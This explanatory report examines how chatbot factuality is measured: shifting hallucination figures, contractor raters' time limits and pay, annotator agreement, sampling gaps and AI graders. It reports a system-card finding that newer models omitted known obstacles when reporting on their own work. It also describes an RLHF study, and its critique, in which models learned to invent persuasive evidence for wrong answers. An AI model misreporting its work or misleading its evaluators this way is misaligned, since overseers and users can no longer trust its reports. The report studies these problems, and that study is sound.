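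The announcement of Astra also gave a hallucination rate, which OpenAI changed twice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the page. OpenAI first listed rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that day it changed them to 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening it had restored the original figures. Astra's rate is 66% lower than Sol's with the first pair and 79% lower with the second.

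OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the test run. That variation is large next to a rate of 4.2%. Chance also adds a margin of error, which for a rate of 4.2% is about 1.8 percentage points either way with 500 answers and about 0.6 with 5,000. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card omits the number of test items for this benchmark, so readers can't calculate the margin.

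Figures from different cards are often not comparable, even for the same model. In OpenAI's chart for GPT-5, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its answers had a major error. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 four months later, it put the same model's rates at 1.1% and 7.3%, according to Aigazine. One rate fell while the other rose, so the test must have changed. On the newer test, 1.5% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's claims were wrong, which was worse than GPT-5 Thinking, and GPT-5.2 Thinking did best at 0.8%. An AI grader with web access counted these errors.

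OpenAI's newest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), appeared on 17 November. One of its main findings, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their own work. Such an omission can mislead a user even if every sentence in the report is true, and a checker who sees only the final answer cannot notice it.

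Anthropic treats honesty and fewer hallucinations as central aims in training Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card. Anthropic tests for false statements about the world separately from "input hallucinations", in which the model is wrong about what it has been given, such as describing a file the user never attached. It also tests whether Claude accepts false premises and whether it abandons a correct answer under pressure. Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure.

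Google's best-documented figures come from FACTS, a set of tests in which AI models grade the answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8%, the highest of the models that Google DeepMind (2025) compared. Its error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on questions that require a web search, and 35% lower on questions it had to answer from its training. The larger gain with search suggests that Google improved how the model finds or uses pages, as well as its recall of facts from training. These results predate Gemini 4 Argon, whose model card Google updated in October 2026 (Google DeepMind, *Model cards*).

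### Whether ratings change Google's models

Google says that raters' scores do not directly affect its algorithms. That statement and the account of Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who entered medical details into Google's model, can both be true, although they seem to conflict.

Google made the statement in December 2024, after TechCrunch reported that Gemini raters could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. In the version Engadget published in *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google adds that raters do many different tasks across its products.

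Taken literally, the statement that ratings help "in aggregate" means they are combined into a test score. If raters judge 10,000 answers accurate or inaccurate, a single label changes the score by 0.01 percentage points, and no label enters the training data.

But the word "directly" means that raters' choices could still adjust a reward model, which would then train the chatbot. The ratings would affect the chatbot only indirectly, but most people would still say they had changed it. Google's emphasis on measurement makes this reading less likely, but the statement doesn't rule it out.

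The statement covers ratings, not corrections. When a worker rewrites an answer or supplies missing facts, developers can train the model to imitate the worker's own words. They can also use the text as the reference answer for a test, but then they must keep it out of the training data, or the test would measure only memory. The worker's task looks the same in both cases, so a worker's account can establish that they corrected answers, but not that the model learned from the corrections.

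Google's research shows that it has used people's work in all of these ways. LaMDA imitated crowdworkers' corrections. *Gemini* (2023) reports that, for the first Gemini models, Google trained reward models on human preferences and had annotators fact-check answers by hand to measure the effect of training aimed at factual accuracy. That training cut the share of inaccurate answers from 6.7% to 3.8%. Human checkers therefore have some direct influence on Google's models, although Google's statement may well be accurate for the ratings it refers to.

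## How working conditions limit the check

A developer can't tell from a label whether the checker searched for an hour or guessed. Most evidence about checkers' working conditions comes from small groups of workers, many of them anonymous, and the companies dispute parts of it.

### Time

The Guardian reported in September 2025 that one rater's time limit for a task at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time the rater had to read, check and rate about 500 words. If the text contained 20 claims and took about two minutes to read, the rater had about 39 seconds left for each claim.

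A rater with 15 minutes to check 20 claims has 45 seconds for each, but a careful check takes longer. Niwa and colleagues' annotators averaged three minutes per claim, so one of them would have needed an hour for 20, even though software had already split the answers into claims and collected about nine pages of evidence for each. In 45 seconds, a rater could look at each page for five seconds. The difference is smaller when an answer contains fewer claims. Answers in the Japanese project averaged 11, so 15 minutes would allow about 80 seconds per claim.

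Technical claims can take far longer to check. To test automatic fact-checkers, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD students check long AI-written research reports in the students' own fields for *DeepFact*. Checking 621 claims took more than 400 hours, or about 39 minutes per claim, including several passes over the claims. In a pilot, a single difficult claim could take hours.

Some checks are much faster. Crowd workers in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) took 85 seconds on average to judge whether a statement was true and give the URL of a page supporting their verdict. For *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), freelancers with fact-checking experience took three to five minutes to label all the facts in a paragraph. At that pace, a four-paragraph answer would take 12 to 20 minutes, so a 15-minute limit can be reasonable when the evidence is easy to find.

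| Check | Time per claim | Time for 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalLogic rater, new limit | 45 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Crowd workers, *In Crowd Veritas* | 85 seconds | 28 minutes |
| GlobalLogic rater, old limit | 90 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Niwa and colleagues | 3 minutes | 1 hour |
| Huang and colleagues, all rounds | about 39 minutes | about 13 hours |

Raters had complained about short time limits before. In 2023, Bloomberg reported deadlines of three minutes for some tasks on Google's chatbot. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, which summarises an Insider report from the same year, gives a range of 60 seconds to several minutes. The raters had to choose the better of two answers, and some said they guessed on technical subjects. One described the problem as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

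A short time limit mainly hurts the search for evidence. A checker may confirm a well-known date in 45 seconds, but that is too little time to search library catalogues for a study that may not exist, or a council's website for figures that the chatbot missed. Wang and colleagues warn in *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a later version of *Factcheck-GPT*, that nobody can read every relevant page in a limited time, so a checker may miss the best evidence.

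Research on crowd workers only partly supports the idea that less time means worse labels. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), a study of statements about COVID-19, later batches of judgements took less time and were less accurate. The paper suggests that workers may have thought or searched less, but it doesn't establish that this caused the decline. In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015), workers matched names in a text to the right person or thing. Slower workers did better on some of these tasks and worse on others, perhaps because people slow down when they are confused. Both papers measured how long workers chose to take. A time limit is different because it stops people who know they need longer.

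Short time limits appear to be common. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company Alphabet, and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviews with 15 of them. 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A third frequently skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. One woman who worked on Google projects through a subcontractor checked facts all day with five minutes per task, which is enough time to check one claim at the Japanese annotators' pace, but not two.

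The survey probably overstates how common these problems are. The union advertised it on social media and through worker networks, which tend to reach people with complaints. The respondents included content moderators and search raters as well as people who check chatbot answers. The union also had a campaign to promote, and its press release, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), quotes its president urging data workers to join.

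Pay rules can cost raters money when they check carefully. A rater at Telus, another of Google's contractors, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company pays only for the estimated time. If a five-minute task takes ten minutes, a rater on $14 an hour earns $7 an hour. According to a former Outlier worker, some of that platform's tasks expire at the time limit and pay nothing. On a five-minute task, a rater who has found no trace of a study after four minutes therefore has a good reason to stop looking.

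### Unfamiliar subjects

AI companies hire many checkers for what the Reuters Institute describes as editorial work, such as judging whether a text is clear and well structured. Those skills don't help much in checking an answer about chemotherapy. Until December 2024, GlobalLogic told raters in its guidelines to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. In the new guidelines, it told them not to skip such prompts, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the subject.

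Engadget, drawing on TechCrunch's report, says raters can still skip a task only if a large part of the information is missing, or if the content is harmful and they have not signed the necessary consent form. One contractor objected that skipping a task was supposed to increase accuracy "by giving it to someone better".

Google told Engadget that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood. Somebody with no medical training can still notice bad formatting, for example. That is a fair point, but the effect on accuracy depends on what happens to the parts nobody judged. If an answer about chemotherapy has a clear layout and a wrong dose, the rater gives it full marks for layout and doesn't rate the dose. The rule does no harm if Google then sends the answer to an oncologist, but if Google averages the marks it has, a dangerous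 answer gets a high score. Google did not make clear in its reply which of these happens.

Lack of expertise mainly makes it harder for raters to judge evidence. A rater who knows nothing about medicine can open the right paper and still not notice that it concerns a different cancer. Even specialists have this problem just outside their own field. In a pilot by Huang and colleagues, people with PhD-level knowledge of reinforcement learning often worked more slowly and made more mistakes when they checked a report on retrieval, another area of language-model research. A journalist checking claims about oncology must be at a greater disadvantage, because the gap between the fields is much wider.

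### Instructions and training

Checkers need written rules for claims that are hard to label. When a search for the invented study by Peters and Lund finds nothing, one checker might label the claim "refuted" and another "not enough information". Both labels are defensible, but a developer who combines them will get a meaningless error rate. Changing the instructions halfway through a project causes the same problem.

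A fact-checker in Florida who took part in the union's survey said that instructions often seem "thrown together" and go through three or four revisions, wasting hundreds of hours. The fact-checker guessed, without data, that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work. Complaints about poor instructions are common. Only 14% of respondents said their employer's standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. Some workers never learn why a reviewer rejected their work, so they can't correct a misunderstanding and may repeat it in hundreds of labels.

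About half of the respondents called their training moderately effective, 36% called it ineffective and 15% highly effective. The survey reports that 87% "regularly" get tasks for which they lack adequate training. That figure appears to include everyone who did not answer "never", so "regularly" is too strong a word for the 37% who chose "at least once per month". A smaller but still high share, 46%, reported getting such tasks several times a week or more.

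A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described almost no training, a target of 97% accuracy, and guidance documents that did not cover the range of answers raters had to judge. Fraizer (2025) reports the same target in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, an article for The Nation, and adds that GlobalLogic had forbidden content moderators to ask each other too many questions. Earlier that year, the company had banned the use of its social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members used them to distribute a survey about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer.

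These restrictions make it harder for raters to agree on how to apply a label. A rater who isn't sure whether an outdated death toll counts as false would normally ask a colleague. If they can't ask and have to reach 97%, they may choose the label a reviewer is most likely to accept. The Guardian interviewed about a dozen raters for a November 2025 article and heard similar complaints, including about vague instructions, little training and unrealistic time limits.

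### Pay and insecure contracts

The median respondent to the union's survey earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. In addition, 26% spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents received any pay for waiting. Someone who works the median hours at the median wage and waits another eight hours unpaid earns less than $12 an hour on average.

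Job insecurity probably harms fact-checking more than low pay does. Many poorly paid raters take pride in their work, but insecurity affects how long they stay and what they are willing to report. The median respondent had been with their employer for a year. GlobalLogic had 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about 1,400 by late May, according to Fraizer, after it laid off hundreds. Layoffs remove people who have learned where chatbots tend to go wrong, and reassignment can have the same effect. One GlobalLogic worker had spent a year learning to evaluate answers for factual accuracy, among other things, when the company changed her tasks without warning, and she now does something different every day.

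Raters who fear for their jobs may also keep quiet about a bad guideline or an impossible time limit. In the survey, 31% of respondents had experienced a suspension, most of them without pay. A subcontractor's employee recalled a meeting in which the head of rating for Google projects told workers to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the contract. If that account is right, the pressure came partly from competition between contractors, so one contractor could not easily have given its raters more time.

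Google says it is not responsible for these conditions. It told Fraizer that Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, employs the raters and is responsible for their working conditions. Whether or not Google is legally responsible, it could ask its contractors for longer time limits because it is their customer.

### Checkers who use AI or choose at random

Some checkers have a chatbot do their work. Cox found that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several for this. One contractor told him it happens "all the time". Another admitted using AI, which "eventually led to my downfall", and described feeling no joy in the work.

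Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor. The company told him that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Cox spoke to only a few contractors and gives no total, so it isn't clear what share of labels such use affects.

Developers pay for human labels because a person can notice errors that a model can't, and a label copied from a chatbot loses that advantage. If two checkers each miss 20% of false claims and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same false claim only 4% of the time. If both copy their verdicts from one chatbot that misses 20%, both will miss the same 20%, and the developer will take their agreement as confirmation. The chatbot is also likely to be wrong about the same obscure facts as the model it is judging. If it accepts the study by Peters and Lund, the developer records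 a human verdict that the study is real and may train the next model on it.

If a company openly uses an AI grader, it knows where the labels came from and can test the grader against people, which it can't do when it thinks the labels are human.

Another contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. One person's ratings do make little difference, but the effect grows if many people do the same. In the earlier example of a reward model, 88% of checkers preferred an honest answer to one with an invented source, and the chatbot learned to give the honest answer 45% of the time when β was 1. If a fifth of those checkers chose at random, the share preferring the honest answer would fall to about 80%,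 and the chatbot would give it only 31% of the time. The effect would be the same if a tenth of the checkers deliberately chose the worse answer.

### Whether better pay removes these limits

Some AI companies now pay far more for expert judgement. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for lawyers in October. Rates vary widely even within a field. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which collects listings from the platforms' job boards, shows that advertised pay for work in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI.

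High pay should help most by attracting experts. Hiring an oncologist to check answers about chemotherapy deals with the main objection to the rule on skipping, but only if the company gives the oncologist those answers. GlobalLogic pays its "super raters" more because most have a master's degree or a doctorate, but they do the same kind of work as generalists, according to Fraizer. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had recruited experts in particular areas of biology but, apart from one task, had given them the same work as everyone else.

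Better-paid work can be just as insecure. Bianet describes a precarious system in which even the most highly qualified workers are expendable. An investigation on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website analysed thousands of job postings for skilled AI trainers from the platform Mindrift and found that they came with no promise of work. It concludes that such companies use their sign-ups to help win contracts from large technology firms.

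Expertise does not guarantee an accurate check either. Huang and colleagues gave their PhD students unusually good conditions. They paid about $30 an hour, let the students choose the reports they felt most confident about, and made full payment depend on passing a hidden test of claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Without AI help, the students labelled only 60.8% of these claims correctly. Four in five of the claims were false, so the students must have missed between about a quarter and a half of the false ones. The researchers had deliberately made those errors hard to spot, and a lawyer paid $400 an hour might do better, but these students knew more about their subject and had more time than most raters do.

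High hourly rates could make time limits tighter. If a lawyer on $400 an hour spends an hour on an answer with 20 claims, the check costs $400, compared with $16 for a generalist on GlobalLogic's starting wage. Over a thousand answers the difference is $384,000, so a company that hires the lawyer has a stronger reason to set a 15-minute limit.

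## Why careful checkers disagree and miss errors

Longer deadlines and better-qualified checkers would prevent many wrong labels, but not all. Two careful people can read the same evidence and choose different labels, or both choose the same wrong one. A shared error is harder to notice because developers tend to treat agreement as a sign of quality.

### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure is the share of claims that two checkers label the same way, but that share can be high for a bad reason. Suppose two checkers each mark 90 of 100 claims supported and 10 refuted, and they agree on 86:

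| | Second checker: supported | Second checker: refuted |
|---|---|---|
| First checker: supported | 83 | 7 |
| First checker: refuted | 7 | 3 |

If both had handed out their labels at random in the same proportions, they would both have chosen "supported" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and "refuted" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would have agreed on 82% of the claims without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

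kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The low figure is fair because both checkers refuted only three of the 17 claims that at least one of them refuted. If each checker had marked 50 claims supported and 50 refuted, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

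Kappa is undefined when both checkers give every claim the same label, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. In their study of AI-written scientific text, Abu Ahmad and colleagues had two annotators judge claims about the philosopher Frantz Fanon. The annotators agreed on all 14 claims that both considered worth checking, but the paper lists their kappa as 0.00. A reader who saw only the kappa would think they had been guessing, so a study should report the raw agreement rate as well.

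### Why some studies find much more agreement

Published kappas for checking AI answers range from almost 0 to almost 1:

| Study | What the checkers had | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alansari and colleagues, first collection | A verified answer and supporting evidence | Not given | 0.94–0.98 |
| Alansari and colleagues, second collection | A verified answer | Not given | 0.92 |
| *Right Answers, Wrong States* | The text to check against | 92% | 0.84 |
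| Abu Ahmad and colleagues, life sciences | A survey paper and search extracts | 85% | 0.57 |
| Abu Ahmad and colleagues, all subjects | A survey paper and search extracts | 72% | 0.30 |
| Abu Ahmad and colleagues, arts and humanities | A reference article and search extracts | 73% | 0.06 |

The highest figures come from the Arabic competition that Alansari and colleagues describe. For its first collection, two annotators labelled 14,059 answers from 17 models and compared each with a previously verified answer. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), two people judged in 50 cases whether a supplied text supported a fact.

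Abu Ahmad and colleagues' annotators had a harder job. They received a long document and some extracts from Google results, so they did not have to search for sources, but nobody had marked the passage that settled a claim or checked that one existed. They had to find the relevant evidence in this material and decide whether it was strong enough.

The contrast suggests that people agree much more when they compare an answer with a known truth than when they have to work out the truth themselves. Most paid checkers have to work it out, so a kappa of 0.94 is a poor guide to the reliability of their labels.

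Other differences between the studies could explain part of the gap. Alansari and colleagues' questions had been filtered for clarity, while software had extracted the scientific claims from longer paragraphs and left some vague. The scientific annotators were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree in the field. Each subject had only two annotators, so the figure of 0.06 comes from a single pair of people and 130 claims.

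That figure also needs careful interpretation because raw agreement in the arts and humanities was no lower than in the study as a whole. The formula implies chance agreement of about 71% there, compared with 60% overall, so the pair must have used one label more often. But they hardly ever agreed on which claims were unsupported.

Niwa and colleagues tested how often annotators agree when they are given the same evidence. Two new annotators relabelled 50 of the Japanese claims using the passage behind the original judgement, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of them. This suggests that people interpret evidence consistently, but it doesn't test how well they search for it. If the original annotators had overlooked a page that contradicted a claim, the new ones would not have seen it either.

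### What careful people disagree about

Checkers can disagree about a claim before they judge whether it is true. Abu Ahmad and colleagues' annotators first decided whether each claim was a scientific claim worth checking, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.29). One claim was that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings for medical implants, with no mention of what they are superior to. Another was that migration caused by climate change can create fertile ground for conflict. One annotator took "conflict" to mean any kind, and the other found the claim too vague to check. More time would not have helped, because they disagreed about what the claim meant.

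People can also apply different standards of proof. One pair of annotators agreed on just 3 of 20 claims about AI systems that generate video, when tossing coins would have led them to agree on about ten. Agreement that low, with a kappa of 0.01, means that one annotator accepted most of the claims and the other rejected most of them. A developer who hired only one of them would get a very different error rate depending on which one it was.

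A label for uncertain cases creates further disagreement. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) first allowed a neutral label for ambiguous or irrelevant claims in *MUCH*, a collection of short answers in English, French, Spanish and German. The neutral label caused most of the disagreements between annotators, so the researchers removed it and had everything labelled again as correct or incorrect. Using only two labels was reasonable for this material because every question came with a Wikipedia page that contained the answer. People could check about 350 of these very short claims an hour.

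Removing the neutral label would do harm when the evidence is incomplete. A checker who finds no trace of the study by Peters and Lund, the invented source in the answer about Harnwick Lido, would have to call it either real or false. A shared rule, such as "incorrect unless you find it", would increase agreement, but checkers would then also mark real but obscure studies as false.

### When checkers agree and are wrong

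Neither kappa nor raw agreement measures accuracy. Huang and colleagues point out that agreement cannot reveal blind spots that all the checkers share. For example, two people who use the same search engine can both miss the council's visitor figures.

Instructions can produce the same effect. Dentan and colleagues told annotators to count a refusal to answer as correct, since it introduces no false content. That rule makes sense in a study of invented facts, but it keeps failures to find information out of the results. If a chatbot writes that it can't find an answer that is on the Wikipedia page, two annotators who follow the rule perfectly will both mark the reply correct.

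Researchers can detect some shared errors by hiding claims with known answers among the others. Huang and colleagues found their PhD students' high error rate this way, using known answers for a quarter of the claims the students checked. To create the false claims, they took sentences from real AI reports and introduced mistakes that models had made in a pilot study. These mistakes included citing the wrong paper, reversing cause and effect, and dropping a qualification so that a finding seemed to apply everywhere.

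A quick look at the source misses many of these errors because the topic, names and numbers all match. The checker has to notice that "in mice" is missing, or that the paper reported only a correlation. Hidden claims test checkers only on the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to include, and a test made of altered sentences gives little evidence of whether checkers would notice a missing source.

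### How fluent answers mislead

Checkers often judge an answer partly by how it looks. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors. They also reported an overwhelming mental load, which makes these shortcuts more tempting.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this problem, which tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing.

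In the reading task, a small model based on Llama 2 received a question about a long story, with two possible answers. It chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

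After the training, people approved the models' output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, but the models were hardly more accurate. Evaluators also accepted far more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on similar judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
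| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its inventions more persuasive. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

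The three-minute limit can't explain the increase, because it was the same before and after training. It did matter, since the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which nobody can read properly in that time.

A more serious objection concerns how the researchers trained the models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that it had cut the stories to about 480 tokens, so the model couldn't have worked out the right answer in some 86–88% of cases. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right.

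Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two reading setups with full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they used the newer model with cut stories, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Wen and colleagues, whose paper doesn't mention the cuts, replied that they had limited the information deliberately because human evaluators often lack the full text too.

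The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it doesn't change the finding that evaluators accepted most of the well-argued wrong answers, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. They also consider the general risk real. Neither experiment used a model comparable to current chatbots.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people with a more recent model, DeepSeek R1. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave each of them eight difficult mathematics, physics or chemistry problems with the model's answers, half of them wrong. Participants saw the answer alone or with one of four kinds of explanation. The shares below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures:

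| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The figures from Palod and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. An argument for the answer made people accept more wrong answers, but it raised their acceptance of correct ones by more. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of five points could easily be chance. The clearest result is that people who couldn't check an answer did little better than guessing, whatever explanation they saw.

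Unlike these participants, fact-checkers can look things up. Splitting an answer into claims also helps, because it removes the confident prose around each statement. But an invented statistic or citation looks just as convincing on its own, and a checker choosing which claims to look up may skip it because it already seems to have a source.

### False quotations in a fact-checked book

Professional fact-checking of a finished text can fail similarly. In May 2026 the American filmmaker and author Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's idea of truth. Five days later the New York Times asked him about several suspicious quotations. He confirmed that AI tools had invented or misattributed them, and took responsibility.

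Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude in his research. He said he marked the information from AI in his notes and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. Wired, which ran an excerpt, said it had verified every quotation in the excerpt, but it didn't check the rest of the book.

The known errors call for different checks:

| Person quoted | Problem | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
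| Kara Swisher, journalist | The quotation didn't sound like her | Search for the words, then ask her |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | It misrepresented her views | Compare it with her work, or ask her |
| Meredith Broussard, writer on technology | She said it in an interview, but Rosenbaum's book credited it to one of hers | Look for the words in the book he cited |
| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | Several words were invented, though the view was his | Compare it word for word with the source |

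Asking the speaker would probably not have caught the last two. Broussard would have recognised her own words, and McIntyre said the quotation did not misrepresent him. Only the original text or recording can show that a quotation is exact and comes from the stated source.

It is unclear from Rosenbaum's account whether he had marked these quotations as coming from AI. If he hadn't, the fact-checker may have had no reason to examine them. If he had, the fact-checker either did not compare them with the originals or missed the differences. Kyle Orland of Ars Technica suggested that one reason is that fact-checkers are used to assuming an author has copied direct quotations word for word. That assumption is reasonable when the writer worked from a transcript, but not when the text has passed through a chatbot.

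Rosenbaum told Orland that the checking had worked "incredibly effectively, but not a hundred percent". He proposed that future checks of AI-researched books include tracing every quotation to its source. The author would then not need to know which passages were risky.

### What a sample leaves out

Companies can check only a small share of chatbot answers, so even perfect checkers would miss rare errors. If one answer in 1,000 contains a particular error, the chance that a random sample of *n* answers contains none is 0.999 to the power of *n*:

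| Answers checked | Chance of seeing no example |
|---|---|
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

If checkers find no instance of an error in a sample of 500 answers, a developer can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one answer in 170. For a chatbot that gives ten million answers a day, an error in one answer in 1,000 still means 10,000 bad answers daily. At that rate, checkers who always recognise the error have a 61% chance of finding none in 500 answers. If they recognise it only 60% of the time, that chance rises to 74%.

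A larger random sample is expensive. At the rate Niwa and colleagues paid, checking 3,000 answers with 20 claims each would cost about USD 450,000. Checking subjects where errors are likely costs less. Suppose an error affects 10% of answers on a subject that accounts for 1% of all questions, and never occurs elsewhere. It affects one answer in 1,000 overall, but checking 29 answers on that subject would give a 95% chance of seeing it.

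Huang and colleagues concentrated on important and risky claims for this reason, but it is hard to know where to look. Complaints from users can help, but people complain about errors they notice, and a user who reads "the council has not published visitor figures" has no reason to complain. Developers also can't use a sample chosen for its risks to estimate the error rate in ordinary use unless they correct for how it was chosen.

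### Languages, fresh news and private documents

Random samples contain few answers in less common languages. If a language accounts for 1% of conversations, a sample of 500 conversations contains about five in that language, too few to estimate an error rate. Developers can add more answers in that language, but they need checkers who read it and know which local sources to trust. Niwa and colleagues' list of approved websites, for example, works only for Japan.

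Alansari and colleagues write that good test material for Arabic is still comparatively limited, especially in specialist fields. An answer to one of their questions on Islam can be right overall but give the wrong verse number or attribute a saying to the wrong source, and a fluent Arabic speaker without religious training could easily miss the error. Dentan and colleagues covered four European languages partly because their software for splitting answers relies on similar punctuation and common words, so extending the test to other languages could take more than translation.

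Fresh news poses a different problem because the evidence changes or doesn't exist yet. In the first hours after an earthquake, a checker may find only early reports that repeat each other. Weeks later, the checker can find a settled death toll but may no longer be able to tell what information was available to the chatbot when it answered. The settled toll may match a number the chatbot guessed, or contradict one it reported faithfully. Niwa and colleagues attach a date to every label, but a checker of news also needs the time of the answer and copies of the pages as they were then.

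A public search may find nothing useful for checking an answer about a private document. If a chatbot summarises a lease, a checker needs the lease itself to confirm that the summary matches. Even then, the checker can't confirm from the lease that it is the latest version or that the landlord has kept to it. Without the lease, the checker can't tell whether a clause exists. The kappas and agreement rates above come from public knowledge, published science or supplied test material, so they don't show how reliably people check answers about leases, medical letters or company files.

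## Checking with AI help, or by AI alone

People can check only a tiny share of what chatbots write, so companies and researchers leave much of the labelling to AI graders, which are language models used as checkers. Other teams keep the human checker and add an AI assistant, which causes different problems.

### How an AI grader works

An AI grader follows much the same steps as a person. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, writes search queries, reads the results and chooses a label. The software then combines the labels into a score.

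Google DeepMind made this method popular with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), described in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE sets aside claims that are irrelevant to the question and labels the rest supported or not supported. It would label the invented study by Peters and Lund "not supported", so the study would count as an error, unlike under the Japanese annotators' rules. But SAFE would give the same label to a real study that its search missed.

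Google DeepMind compared SAFE, its AI fact-checker, with crowd workers on about 16,000 facts from biographies. Their labels matched on 72% of the facts. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and found SAFE right in 76, the crowd workers in 19 and neither in 5. SAFE cost USD 0.19 per answer and the crowd workers USD 4. If every matching label was correct, SAFE was about 93% accurate and the crowd workers 77%, but SAFE and the crowd workers may have made some of the same mistakes. The comparison was uneven because the crowd workers used only Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web.

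Later graders change individual steps. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriScore extracts only claims that a search could verify, and FaStFact skips some searches when the model is already confident. Skipping searches saves money but relies on the model's memory. *EAVer* (2026) points out that most graders handle each claim separately and so search repeatedly for the same evidence. Its own grader reuses the evidence it finds. To check the answer about Harnwick Lido, the fictional pool, it could fetch the timetable once and use it for several claims.

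A grader built for simple facts may do badly on harder material. SAFE, for example, mostly uses short extracts from search results. Huang and colleagues built a grader that queries whole documents, and it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on AI-written research reports.

### How well AI labels match human labels

A grader can misjudge an answer because it was instructed to check the wrong thing. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested this on 900 answers from three small models. Each question came with a short reference answer. One person labelled all 900 answers, looking things up when the reference was not enough, and a second labelled 300 of them. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.81.

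Suppose the reference answer for the lido's opening year is "1963", and a chatbot answers "1963, on the site of an old brickworks". If the brickworks existed, the answer is true, but the reference doesn't support all of it. One set of instructions in effect told the graders to count anything missing from the reference as a hallucination. Another told them to count only contradictions and false details, which was also the rule for the human annotators. The table adds up the results for four of the seven graders:

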